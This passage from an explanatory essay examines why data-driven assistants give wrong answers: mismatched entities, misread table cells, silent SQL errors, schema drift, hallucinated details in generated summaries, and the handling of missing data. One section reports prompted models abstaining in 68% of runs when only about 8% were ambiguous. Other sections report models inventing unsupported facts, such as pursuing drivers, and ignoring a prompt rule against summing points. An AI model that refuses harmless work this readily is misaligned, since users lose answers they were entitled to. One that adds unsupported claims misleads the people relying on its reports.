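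Showing a model the candidates may not help it choose the right one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there was more than one Alex. The models picked the right tool every time. But when they had to act without asking, they used it on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs, and giving them a list of retrieved candidates left the rate at 26%. The rate was 20% on tasks with shared names and 90% to 100% on tasks where the right choice depended on a date or time, typically because the model chose a similar event from the calendar. A sports assistant has the same difficulty with "the Keller match" when Keller has played three times this week. The researchers designed the tasks to be confusing, so these rates don't predict how often mix-ups happen in ordinary use.

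### Identifiers and short lists of candidates

The standard protection is an identifier, a code that belongs to only one record. The program works out once which player the user means, then uses `player_4471` instead of "Keller" in every later lookup, so another Keller in the database can't cause confusion. The hard part is matching the user's words to the right code, which is much easier with fewer candidates.

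In Match Chat, the user has already selected a match, so the program only has to choose between two players. A small language model labels each word in the question by its part of speech, which picks out the names. The program then checks each name's spelling and whether it belongs to the selected match. "Keller" might fit several people in a database of professionals, but it can only mean one person in Keller v Osei. According to Baughman and colleagues, the model labels 94.7% of words correctly in general web text. They give no separate figure for players' names, which are probably harder to label than ordinary words.

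A short list of the players in the match can't help when both share a surname, as Venus and Serena Williams did in nine Grand Slam singles finals. It can also cause errors if the program corrects an unfamiliar name to the closest one on the list. Suppose a fan watching Keller v Osei asks about a player called Kellner, who is on another court. The program would answer about Keller, when it would be safer to ask which player the fan meant.

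Match Chat has a separate step that makes pronouns agree with the selected player's profile, masculine for the men's tour and feminine for the women's. This stops a stray "his" from causing confusion in later steps during a women's match. But it can't show which player the fan means, because both players in a singles match are on the same tour and "she" fits either. The player has to be identified from the fan's menu choices or the conversation.

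The conversation often doesn't make clear who or what the user is asking about. After the reply "Keller leads Osei by three to two", the question "how old is she?" could be about either player. A program can store the identifier of the player the user last asked about and assume that "she" means that player, which will usually be right. If the reply then names the player ("Keller is 24"), the user can spot a wrong guess.

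When several candidates remain, the program needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the best one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe a rule that scores each candidate from 0 to 1 and accepts the best only if its score is above a minimum and beats the next best by a set margin. With a minimum of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, a score of 0.90 is accepted if the runner-up has 0.40, but not if the runner-up has 0.85.

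In their experiment, the models were prompted to compare candidates in this way and to stop if the choice was unclear. Wrong choices fell to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 32%. The models stopped in 68% of runs, although the published success rates imply that only about 8% of runs had no single right answer. This much caution may be sensible before deleting a file, but it would make a score assistant nearly useless. Looking up a score does no harm, so the program can fetch the values for both candidates and label each one.

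Identifiers can cause mix-ups too. Tickers, for example, are sometimes reassigned. At the start of 2022, META was the ticker of an investment fund, and by that summer it belonged to Facebook's parent company. A price history keyed by ticker would combine the fund's prices with the company's. Codes also differ between suppliers, so a system that combines a score feed with a separate source of biographies needs a list matching one supplier's codes to the other's. If a player's entry in that list is wrong, the same mix-up will happen every time someone asks about that player.

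### Reading the wrong cell

Even with the right record, a model can pick up the wrong value if it has to find it in a table. A language model takes in text as a sequence, so the program has to flatten the table first, and this can remove information that the layout conveyed. Here are some invented serving figures as comma-separated text (CSV):

```
player,in,won,in,won
Keller,41,30,18,9
Osei,38,27,22,12
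```

In the original table, the heading "first serve" covered the first two number columns and "second serve" covered the other two. CSV can't show that a heading covers two columns, so the table now has two columns headed "won". If a fan asks how many second-serve points Osei has won, the assistant could answer 27 instead of 12. HTML and LaTeX, the languages used for web pages and many scientific papers, can keep such headings, but HTML in particular makes the text much longer.

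Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave five models the same 1,089 artificial tables in six formats, with about four questions per table. Format made little difference to accuracy, which was between 80.8% and 81.3% for five of the formats, including CSV and HTML. Accuracy was 77.7% for LaTeX, partly because 2.7% of the replies were unusable, compared with 0.15% or less for the other formats. Table structure mattered more. Accuracy fell when tables had merged cells, and again when they had several levels of headings. Those tables were also larger on average, which may explain part of the drop.

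These scores measure misreading only indirectly. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers and allowed a small tolerance, the scores were between 93% and 95%, so many of the apparent errors were probably differences in notation. But the team had kept only questions that two small models both answered as expected, which removed many of the hard ones. On real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, the models scored only about 29%, whether the tables were in HTML, LaTeX or the team's own format.

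Other tests don't agree on a best format:

- HTML gave the best results for most models in *TeleTables* (2026), which used tables from telecoms. Markdown, a lighter plain-text format, was competitive and used 42% fewer tokens. Pictures of tables did worse: one model scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with HTML.
- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with Markdown in 11 agents. HTML was more accurate in seven of them, and the differences were generally modest.
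- In *TableEval* (2025), HTML and LaTeX scored about two points higher than Markdown, mainly on questions about the structure of the table.
- For writing whole reports from industrial tables, Markdown was best with all three models in *T2R-bench* (2025). Misunderstanding the table's structure accounted for 16% of the errors in that test.

Feeds usually arrive as JSON, which repeats the label next to each value. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that this helps models look up single values but makes them worse at calculations that depend on the order of several rows, such as finding the longest run of points.

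The format of the data probably matters less than how much of it the model receives. If a program extracts only the value needed to answer the question and sends it with a full label, such as `osei_second_serve_points_won: 12`, the model has no other cell to read by mistake. The program can also do any sorting or adding. Match Chat's extractors come close to this, but they only work for questions that someone anticipated.

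### Queries that run but answer a different question

When no extractor fits the question, an assistant can have a model write an SQL query, which tells the database which rows to select and what to count, add up or sort. For example, a model might write this query to find out how many regular-season games the basketball player Kobe Bryant won (the table and column names are invented):

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
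FROM player_games
WHERE player = 'Kobe Bryant'
  AND season_type = 'regular'
  AND team_won = 1
```

The database checks that the query is valid SQL and that the table and columns exist, but it can't check whether the query matches the question. If `player_games` has a row for every game that Bryant's team played, including games he missed, the query will run normally and return a number that is too high.

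*TAHOE* (2026) calls this a semantic error, in contrast to a syntax error, which the database rejects. In one of its examples, the query returns only the top row, but the user also wanted ties. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), the query returns 0 when the right answer is 26. A false zero is easy to believe, and a query can produce one by filtering on "Regular" when the database spells it "regular".

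In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) show how common silent errors can be. They asked GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about a standard test database of customers, orders and suppliers. In one version, the model had to guess the table and column names. In the other, a program read the current names from the database, gave them to the model and checked the column references in the model's query before running it.

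| Result | Names not supplied | Names supplied and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 | 313 |
| Ran, but returned the wrong data | 1 | 174 |
| Failed with an error | 488 | 13 |

Supplying the names made the system far more useful, but it also raised the number of silent errors, where a query runs but returns the wrong data, from 1 to 174. The program can detect a failed query and try again or apologise, but nothing stops the assistant from presenting wrong data as the answer.

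Nearly all the remaining failures were on the 300 complex questions. The model got about 41% of these right, compared with at least 95% of the simple and medium ones. The team estimates that 60% to 70% of the silent errors came from grouping or totalling rows at the wrong level. The rest were split about equally between combining tables wrongly and leaving out or reversing a condition. Other systems fail in other ways. In most of the SQL versions that *UniQL* (2026) covers, the main problems were wrong filter values and wrong tables or columns.

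GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones do better. The specialised model that Chen and colleagues trained for Alibaba's product correctly answered 97.8% of their routine sports questions and 74.0% of their harder ones, so complicated statistics still cause errors.

Asking the model to correct its own query helps mostly with errors that the database reports. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction fixed almost all the queries that had failed for reasons other than running out of time. It didn't fix queries that ran but retrieved the wrong data, for example because the model had confused two columns with similar names.

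### Three wrong answers about basketball

Chen and colleagues describe three such errors from Alibaba's sports assistant. Some of the assistant's instructions apply to every question. Others, called skills, cover one type of question, such as leaderboards, and the system loads them when they seem relevant. When a query goes wrong, it therefore matters whether the model had the instruction it needed.

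The assistant reported that Kobe Bryant had won 920 regular-season games in his career. The correct figure was 836. The query correctly selected Bryant, the regular season and his team's wins, but it also counted 84 games in which he did not play.

The model had been told to count a game only if the player had more than zero minutes or more than zero in at least one core statistic. Following this rule would have prevented the error. The second option presumably covers games with no minutes on record. When the researchers added the rule to the query, the count fell from 920 to 836, which accounts for the whole error. The assistant kept returning 920 when they repeated the question, so the error was probably not random.

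Repeating the rule in the instructions probably wouldn't help, since it was already there. Chen and colleagues recommend training the model on more examples that require the rule, with different players and different kinds of missed game. They also mention constraining execution as a general remedy for ignored rules. For instance, the database could include a ready-made table of the games each player appeared in, so that the model wouldn't have to add the condition itself. The full table would still be needed for other questions, such as how many games the team won while Bryant was injured.

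**Daniel Gafford's shooting.** A user asked for the career leaders in field-goal percentage, which is shots made divided by shots attempted, excluding free throws. Such a list needs a minimum number of shots, or a player who made the only shot he took would rank first with 100%. The standard minimum is 2,000 shots made, but the query used 2,000 shots attempted.

Gafford had made 1,660 of 2,364 shots, so he passed the wrong threshold of 2,000 attempts and ranked first with 70.22%. The correct threshold was 2,000 made shots, which excludes him and puts DeAndre Jordan first with 67.34%. The difference is large because a player with Gafford's accuracy makes only about 1,400 shots in 2,000 attempts. Gafford's percentage was correct, so checking it against the database would not have revealed the error.

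In this case, the leaderboard skill explained how to calculate the percentage and which games to include, but it did not give the threshold. The model may have imperfectly recalled the figure of 2,000 from its training text. Training it to follow instructions more closely wouldn't have helped, because no instruction covered the threshold. The recommended fix is to add the threshold and its source to the skill, while still letting users set their own.

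A user asked about the number and accuracy of Stephen Curry's three-point shots over his career. The assistant gave only regular-season figures and didn't say that it had left out the playoff figures. Under the team's grading standard, an answer about a player's overall career should include both.

The relevant skill was loaded, but it didn't tell the model to fetch figures for both kinds of game. The instructions for all questions told the model to say when its data was incomplete, but nothing indicated that regular-season figures alone were incomplete for this question. Chen and colleagues grouped this failure with two similar ones and changed the skill to call for both sets of figures for questions about an overall career. When the Curry question was repeated, the assistant reported the two sets separately. The average score on related test questions rose by 9.29 points, though this reflects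 the whole update and not just the Curry question.

People could disagree about whether the original answer was wrong, because basketball websites often list regular-season and playoff records separately, and many fans take "career" figures to mean the regular season. The revised skill still uses the regular season when the user doesn't specify. Adding "in the regular season" to the original answer would have fixed most of the problem.

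| Case | Error in the query | Was the rule in the instructions? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant | Counted games he did not play in | Yes, but the model ignored it | Train the model on the rule, or enforce it with a program |
| Gafford | Applied the threshold to attempts | No | Add the threshold to the leaderboard skill |
| Curry | Left out the playoffs | No | Add the playoffs to the career-statistics skill |

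The system must store the exact text the model had when it wrote the query, so that someone can check whether a rule was missing or the model ignored it. The rule may also exist in a skill that the system didn't load. In that case, both the rule and the model may be fine, and the fix is to change when the skill loads.

Adding another rule after every failure does little when the model already ignores the relevant rule, and a longer list of instructions gives it more to overlook. The approach is still tempting because editing instructions is quicker than training a model. Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show whether missing or ignored rules are more common.

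### Renamed fields and changed definitions

An assistant can follow the right rule and still be wrong because the database has changed since someone wrote the rule. Chen and colleagues report that over six months their product gained three data sources and more than 100 fields changed. Instructions and example queries written for the old fields stay out of date until someone updates them.

A renamed field usually causes a visible error. If `field_goals_made` becomes `fgm`, the old query fails, and the program can look up the current names and try again. The system that Mishra and colleagues built reads the names only at startup, so it would miss a change made while it was running. A retry can also replace the visible error with a wrong answer. If the model can't find the column for shots made, it may use shots attempted instead, which would put Gafford back at the top of the list.

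A changed definition may not trigger an error message. Suppose a column called `wins` covers only the regular season, and the supplier then starts including playoff games. Old queries still run, but the totals go up. Share splits cause a similar problem. In a ten-for-one split, each share becomes ten, and the price of one falls by about 90% without shareholders losing anything. If the assistant compares today's price with an unadjusted price from before the split, it will wrongly report a crash.

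Reorganised tables also cause errors. In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of change to a database: adding, removing, renaming, splitting and merging, for both columns and whole tables. They kept the questions the same and gave the models a description of each new layout. Changes to tables reduced accuracy more than changes to columns, probably in part because splitting a table forces the model to work out how the parts fit together. For example, if a supplier moves playoff games into a separate table, a query that reads only the old table will repeat the mistake about Curry.

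Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with many different layouts, which improved accuracy by up to 33 points on some kinds of change. The models they tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current models may do better. But training can't teach a model that a column's meaning has changed if its name and description stay the same.

Whoever runs the database can make these changes easier to notice by renaming a column whenever its meaning changes, so that old queries fail instead of returning a different number. They can also rerun a few questions whose answers should never change. Bryant retired in 2016, so his total should still be 836 after every update.

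## Why do generated summaries add facts or get them wrong?

Even when the program has fetched the right, current records, the language model can make mistakes while turning them into prose. Researchers call this task data-to-text generation. Typical examples are writing a weather forecast from a table of measurements, a phone description from a list of specifications, or a match report from a scoring log.

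The risk grows with the length of the answer the user asks for. The answer "Keller, by three to two" only copies two numbers from the record. To summarise a match, the model has to choose facts, put them in order, compare them and make the result pleasant to read, and each step can add something that the record doesn't support. Suppose the assistant has only the small record of Keller v Osei and writes: "Keller leads by three break points to two after Osei had drawn level, but Keller has wasted more chances in a tense match that looks set for a decider."

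| Part of the summary | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| Keller leads by three to two | Yes |
| Osei had drawn level | No. The record has totals but not the order in which they built up |
| Keller has wasted more chances | Yes, after a subtraction: Keller missed six and Osei missed one |
| The match is tense | No. No field measures tension |
| It looks set for a decider | No. The record doesn't show who won the first set |

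Osei really had drawn level, at two each, but the model could only have guessed it.

Models are good at restating facts from the prompt, which is the simplest part of the job. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models between one and nine facts and asked for a sentence or two covering all of them. A model judge scored the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96. The models didn't have to select facts or do arithmetic, so those steps probably account for most of the higher error rates in longer summaries.

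### Basketball reports and hand-marked errors

Much of the early research used basketball data. In 2017, Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush studied neural networks that wrote game reports from box scores, which are tables of player and team statistics. They measured accuracy with a program that extracted facts from each report and looked them up in the table. Later systems planned the content before writing it but still made factual errors. In 2020, Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter proposed a slower but more reliable way to measure accuracy, in which people read each report and mark every wrong fact.

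Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, used a version of that method to test large language models on the same task. They had two models from 2024 summarise 30 NBA games, each from a log of more than 450 events. The models received each log in three forms. One annotator marked 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries, about 18 per summary.

| Form of the log | Llama 3.1 70B, errors per 100 words | Qwen2.5 72B, errors per 100 words |
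|---|---|---|
| Original text descriptions | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with one row per event | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

The summaries averaged 400 to 500 words, so even the JSON version left roughly ten errors in each.

Kim and colleagues found that format made little difference when models looked up values in tables. The large gain here probably came more from the preparation than from JSON itself. For the table and JSON versions, the researchers split each description into separate fields for the player, action, distance and score. The original log also shortened names to forms such as "L. James", which the researchers blame for some of the wrong names. But the JSON logs had 70,000 to 80,000 tokens, compared with 13,000 for the original text, and a live assistant with a few seconds to reply may not be able to process that many.

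The errors were of several kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Llama, per 100 words | Qwen, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | A "10-0 run" when the scores over that stretch were 6 and 7 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Wrong description | A "layup" that was really a jump shot | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Wrong name | Baskets credited to the wrong player | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Opinion | "Pivotal moment" | 0.31 | 0.61 |
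| Misleading context | A player who wasn't in the game | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Impossible to check | "Third straight victory" | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Many of the wrong numbers came from unrequested sums. The prompt included an instruction not to calculate individual players' points, but Llama did so anyway. In one summary, it gave the Lakers' two leading scorers a combined 63 points when they had 77. A summary can also imply a sum without stating a number. Saying that a team "tied it" with a three-pointer implies that the scores were then equal, but in one case they were not.

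A player's fame may also contribute to errors. Both models credited LeBron James with baskets that his less famous teammate Dalton Knecht had scored, although Sundararajan and colleagues saw this bias towards stars only occasionally.

Opinions are the hardest errors to count. A second annotator checked nine of the summaries, and the two annotators agreed on 108 of 112 number errors but on only 4 of 13 opinions. Someone who enjoys lively sports writing would mark fewer phrases as errors than someone who wants only the facts, and neither would be clearly wrong.

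### Error rates for newer models

A study by Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek in 2024 found at least one error in 76% to 86% of texts from small open models, across five subjects. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used the same data to test newer models. A model judge, GPT-5.1, counted the errors in each text:

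| Subject | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General descriptions of people and things | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey reports | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Chart captions | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

Weather was the hardest subject for both Qwen models, probably because a forecast condenses a long series of measurements. The weather input averaged about 3,300 tokens, ten times as many as for a hockey game. Larger models mostly made fewer errors, but GPT-4.1 made twice as many as Qwen3 32B when describing phones. The judge ranked the systems much as human annotators did, but the annotators often disagreed with one another about which statements were misleading or impossible to check, so those counts are less certain.

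Figures for more recent models come from Formula 1. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), models explained strategic decisions, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. Because the race data was complete, the test could measure both how many of a model's claims the data supported and how many of the relevant facts the model mentioned. These are the results in English, with a last column that multiplies the number of claims by the share without support:

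| Model | Claims supported | Relevant facts covered | Claims per text | Unsupported claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 73% | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 84% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 53% | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 47% | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 42% | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82% | 76% | 9.6 | 1.7 |

Most of the models made about one unsupported claim per text. Some of these claims contradicted the data, and others went beyond it. The results for Grok and DeepSeek are based on fewer cases because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked 71 of their English questions.

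Results were worse for open-ended requests. When DeepSeek was asked to recap a whole race, only 49% of its claims had support, and it still left out more than half of the relevant facts. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%, so the omissions were not simply the result of a prompt that asked for too little.

### Catch Me Up at Wimbledon

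A year before Match Chat, IBM had trouble with a simpler product at Wimbledon. IBM (2024) announced Catch Me Up in June 2024 as a feature that would use match data and its Granite language model to write short stories about singles players. It went live on 1 July, and fans soon found mistakes. ITPro's *Wimbledon’s new Catch Me Up AI feature promises to keep fans up* (2024) and Consultancy.uk's *Wimbledon AI app mocked for unforced errors* (2024) list these among others:

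| What the app showed | The facts | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Raducanu was the British No. 1 | She was No. 3 | Stale value or invented addition |
| Raducanu had 11 wins in 2024 | She had 14 | Stale value or wrong statistic |
| Zhang Shuai and Daria Kasatkina were "two up-and-comers" | They were 35 and 27 | Invented addition |
| Jelena Ostapenko had 25 wins | She had 24 | Wrong statistic |
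| Anna Kalinskaya had 20 wins | She had 25 | Stale value or wrong statistic |

The mistakes are well documented, but explanations of their causes are guesses. Kevin Farrar, who runs IBM's sports partnerships in the UK, spoke to ITPro about the feature in general and didn't explain any particular error.

The claim about Raducanu's ranking was once true, since she was the top British woman until 2023. The app may have used an old record, or the model may have relied on old articles in its training text. The results from Kochelka and colleagues make it less likely that the model was given the right ranking but overrode it. They changed some facts in their data to false ones to see whether models would "correct" them from memory, and this lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 points out of 5. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout giving the correct date of 1620 for the Battle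 of White Mountain when the data said 2013. But they tested newer models than the one behind Catch Me Up, and that older model may have followed its data less closely.

Another possibility is that the data didn't include a British ranking. A player's world ranking and nationality aren't enough to identify the British No. 1 without the rankings of the other British players. To use the title in an impressive opening line, a model would then have had to guess who held it.

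The win totals are a better clue. A player's wins for the year can't go down, so an out-of-date total can be too low but not too high. Out-of-date data could therefore explain the totals for Raducanu and Kalinskaya, which were too low, but not Ostapenko's, which was one win too high. A different rule about which matches count could produce errors in both directions, much as Alibaba's assistant gave Kobe Bryant too many wins by including games he missed. The three errors may also have had different causes. Some of these figures appeared in a panel of statistics, so the language model may not have produced them.

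The model seems to have added "up-and-comers" to make the preview more interesting. This would have been easy to catch if the data included the players' ages, though a program would need a rule for how old an up-and-comer can be. Kasatkina, at 27, is a more debatable case than Zhang.

IBM told ITPro that people check all the AI-generated content, so the reviewers apparently missed these errors. Farrar called the feature a pilot and said that mistakes were "the nature of AI" and that the important thing was to find and fix them quickly. The app corrected several of them soon after fans complained. Blaming the nature of AI is reasonable for a phrase like "up-and-comers" but less convincing for a count of wins, which an ordinary program can produce without a language model. Reviewers are also least likely to catch a wrong count, because "11 wins" looks no more suspicious than "14 wins" to someone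 who doesn't look it up.

### A writer that invents rivals when data runs short

Formula 1 also provides an experiment on why models add facts. *Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026) describes a system that reads the official live timing during a race, simulates the remaining laps 2,000 times, and has a language model write short strategy briefings in English, Spanish and Portuguese. It ran at the Austrian and British Grands Prix in 2026. Before the system publishes a briefing, a verifier program compares each claim with the race data and marks it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

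Santillana wanted briefings that were livelier than a template but just as faithful, so the verifier also screened the texts used to train the writer. The process had four steps:

1. Take the race data at seven points in each of 145 past races, in three languages, which gives 3,045 cases.
2. Ask GPT-4o to write a natural commentary for each case from that data alone.
3. Keep the commentary if it contains at least one checkable claim and no contradicted ones. Otherwise, try twice more.
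4. If no attempt passes, use a template sentence instead.

Of the final texts, 2,494 came from GPT-4o and 551 from the template. Santillana then trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, the terse one on template sentences alone and the rich one on the screened texts.

Both versions were accurate when the data was plentiful. With six cars in the data, the rich version was more vivid and the verifier confirmed every claim. When the data contained only the leading driver and the age of his tyres, the terse version stayed short and faithful, but the rich version invented pursuing drivers, the gaps between them and the tyres they were using. One phrase was "closing in at 1.8s on fresher mediums". This matters because the data is often thin early in a race or after a break in the feed.

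Santillana repeated the rich training with three other base models, meaning the general-purpose models that the training starts from:

| Base model | Parameters | Output with only one car in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Invented a driver who doesn't exist in Formula 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | Invented pursuers, gaps and tyres |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Stayed vague: "the rest of the field chasing hard" |
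| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Added real drivers who weren't in the data |

According to Santillana, the rich texts taught the models a style that needs several facts per sentence, and when the data held fewer, the models made up the rest. Santillana says Phi-4-mini avoided this because it was better at following the instruction to use only the data. Size doesn't explain which models failed, since the smallest and largest both did.

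The first part is persuasive because the two Qwen versions differed only in their training texts. It also fits a result from Santillana's other paper. Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B both invented drivers after the rich training, but about 99% of their claims were supported after training on template text. However, the template-text tests used plentiful data that closely resembled the training examples, so they don't show how the models would have handled a single car.

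The second part is weaker. The main evidence that Phi-4-mini follows instructions better is that it didn't invent drivers, which is the behaviour we are trying to explain. The four models come from four families and differ in many other ways, including their original training data. Phi-4-mini's output wasn't strictly faithful either, because data about one car can't show that anyone is "chasing hard", although the output was too vague to be proved wrong.

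The screening may have contributed to the problem. Santillana writes that the data supported every claim in the texts that passed, but the rule in step 3 rejected only claims that the data contradicted. The data can't contradict a mention of a rival it doesn't include, so a text with such a mention could pass as long as it also included a claim that could be checked. If some of the training texts had such extras, the rich version may have learned from them to add facts. Santillana doesn't report how many unverifiable claims got through.

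Other experiments also suggest that training can backfire when it doesn't match later use. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 40,000 pairs of short fact lists and human-written texts. The 32B model's errors in ice hockey reports fell from 0.63 to 0.02 per text. But the 1.7B model's errors in weather forecasts, which have much longer inputs than the training pairs, rose from 6.10 to 16.66. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), extra training reduced a model's share of faithful texts from 47% to 27% and raised the share with a wrong name or other entity to 40%, though each figure is based on only 30 texts.

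The Pitwall test is also small. Santillana calls it a qualitative audit and gives no failure rates, so the test shows that three of the models sometimes invent rivals but not how often they would in a real race. The result also depended on settings, since inventions returned when the model chose its words with some randomness, or when it was compressed in one particular way to save memory. Santillana could not reproduce an earlier finding that the terse version repeated itself late in a race.

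Santillana chose the Phi-4-mini version for the live system. The paper suggests that the other models could be made usable by either switching off the rich style when the data has too few cars or training them on thin data with suitably modest texts. Song and colleagues found some support for the second idea. When they trained a small model on partial versions of 100 records per subject instead of the full records, its errors fell in all five subjects, including from 0.26 to 0.04 per text in ice hockey. However, cutting up the records also produced many more training examples, and the tests used only full records.

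### When a summary becomes a source

An error in a live answer usually reaches only one user. But if the system stores the answer and uses it as data for later ones, the error can reach everyone who asks about the same subject.

Match Chat has a store of this kind, containing background texts that a model wrote in advance about players and courts. According to Baughman and colleagues, the system sent these texts directly to users and also put them into the prompts for new answers. Review by editors seems to have been optional.

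Suppose one of these texts describes Keller as "a former junior champion" when she never won a junior title. If the model repeats the phrase to a fan, a judge that compares the answer with the supplied facts will pass it. A check against the original records could have caught the false claim when it first appeared. Once the claim is in the store, even a stricter judge would pass the answer, because it matches the supplied facts.

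Even a low error rate adds up across many stored summaries. A Grand Slam has 256 singles players, 128 men and 128 women. If each player had one summary, and the summaries averaged 0.8 unsupported claims, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations of Formula 1 strategy did, the collection would start with about 200 unsupported claims. The true figure could be much lower for short biographies or after careful editing. A few editors could realistically review 256 texts before a tournament, but they couldn't review every live answer. Making review optional therefore gives up the main advantage of writing the texts in advance.

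Stored text also goes out of date, often in ways that are hard to detect. For example, a summary written the day before the tournament might include the sentence "Keller has won 30 matches this year but has yet to beat a top-ten player." By the second week, she has won four more, one of them against the world No. 6. The score feed has all four results, but both halves of the sentence are now false. Unlike a value in a feed, the sentence has no key, so nothing links "yet to beat a top-ten player" to the result that made it untrue.

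The model may then receive the old sentence and the new results in the same prompt. The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues with outdated official guidance suggests that the model could easily follow the old sentence. Their documents were genuine guidance, not summaries by another model, so the experiment supports the general worry but doesn't show how often stored summaries would cause errors.

Rewriting the summaries regularly helps only if the program works from the original records. If it gives the model last week's summary to update, the junior title will stay in the text, and the new version will look more trustworthy because of its recent date.

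A safer design keeps changing values out of the stored prose. The system can store "Keller has won {wins_this_year} matches this year" and fill in the number when someone asks. That doesn't work for descriptions such as "yet to beat a top-ten player", so the system also needs to save a list of the records behind each summary and withdraw the text when one of them changes. For a player's recent form, that would mean a new summary after every match.

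## What should the assistant say when the data is missing or late?

Feeds can break, fall behind, or lack the value the user wants, and the assistant still has to reply. Suppose the live feed for Keller v Osei stops after the 15:42:10 snapshot. At 15:50:10 a fan asks, "Who has won more break points, and have they played before?" The head-to-head record, in which Keller won three of their four earlier matches, is still available because the system froze it before the tournament.

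One of the assistant's four options is abstention, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because the data does not support an answer.

| Option | Example reply | Cost to the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the model's memory | "Keller has won more, four to two. She also won both their earlier matches." | The break-point count is a guess and the record is two matches out of date, but both sound certain |
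| Answer the supported part | "Keller won three of their four earlier matches. I can't get today's break-point count at the moment." | The fan learns nothing about today's match |
| Give the last known value with its time | "At 15:42, Keller led by three break points to two. Live updates have stopped since then. Keller won three of their four earlier matches." | The fan has to judge whether an eight-minute-old count is good enough, and may overlook the time |
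| Abstain | "I can't get match data at the moment. Please try again in a few minutes." | The fan gets neither figure, although the system had both |

The model's memory is the worst source for the break points, but it is fine for things that don't change, such as how a tie-break works. However, a model can slip from one kind of question to the other without any sign in the wording. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a case in which a model did a calculation from its own financial knowledge when it should have said it had too little information.

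The assistant should probably give this fan the last value along with its time. If the count changes about every ten minutes, there is a 55% chance that it has changed in the eight minutes since the snapshot, but "at 15:42, Keller led" is still true. The choice also depends on what the user will do with the answer. An eight-minute-old share price with a clear time is useful to someone following the market but risky for someone about to place an order.

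### How old is too old for the present tense?

A scoring rule can help determine when the assistant should stop writing "Keller leads" and start giving the time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) gives a correct answer one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer minus *k* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), so with the paper's penalty of four, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

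For a live value, the chance that it is still right is e^(−rate × age), from the delay formula. Setting this equal to *k*/(*k* + 1) gives a maximum age:

```
maximum age = ln((k + 1) / k) / rate
```

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Score that changes every 40 seconds | Count that changes every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28 s | 6 min 56 s |
| 4 | 80% | 9 s | 2 min 14 s |
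| 9 | 90% | 4 s | 1 min 3 s |

The penalty is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does, so a tennis app and a brokerage should choose different rows. The rule also allows only two options, answering or staying silent. The assistant can instead give the value with its date or time, so when the limit is passed, it should usually change the wording rather than withhold the number.

### Missing evidence and evidence of absence

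An assistant can notice a gap in its data and still draw a false conclusion from it. Chen and colleagues describe a question to Alibaba's sports assistant about the basketball player James Harden and a visit to China in 2026. The assistant replied that no public information was available, then stated that Harden had not travelled with the team, although its search had found no evidence either way.

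How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find something. Suppose that, before searching, it is equally likely that Harden travelled or stayed at home. If he had travelled, the search would have found a report of it 30% of the time, and if he had stayed, it would have found none. After an empty search:

```
chance that he stayed = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%
```

That is barely higher than the 50% before the search. If a search would have found a report of a trip 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 99%, and "he did not travel" would be a reasonable answer.

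Some feeds are complete enough for the assistant to infer from a missing entry that something didn't happen. If a working point-by-point log has no ace by Osei, she has not hit one. The assistant can infer that Keller is fit from her absence from an injury list only if the list covers every player. If the feed shows no third conversion by Osei after 15:42, during the outage, the assistant can't tell whether she made one. The program should send the model different values for "zero" and "unknown", because a blank field could mean either.

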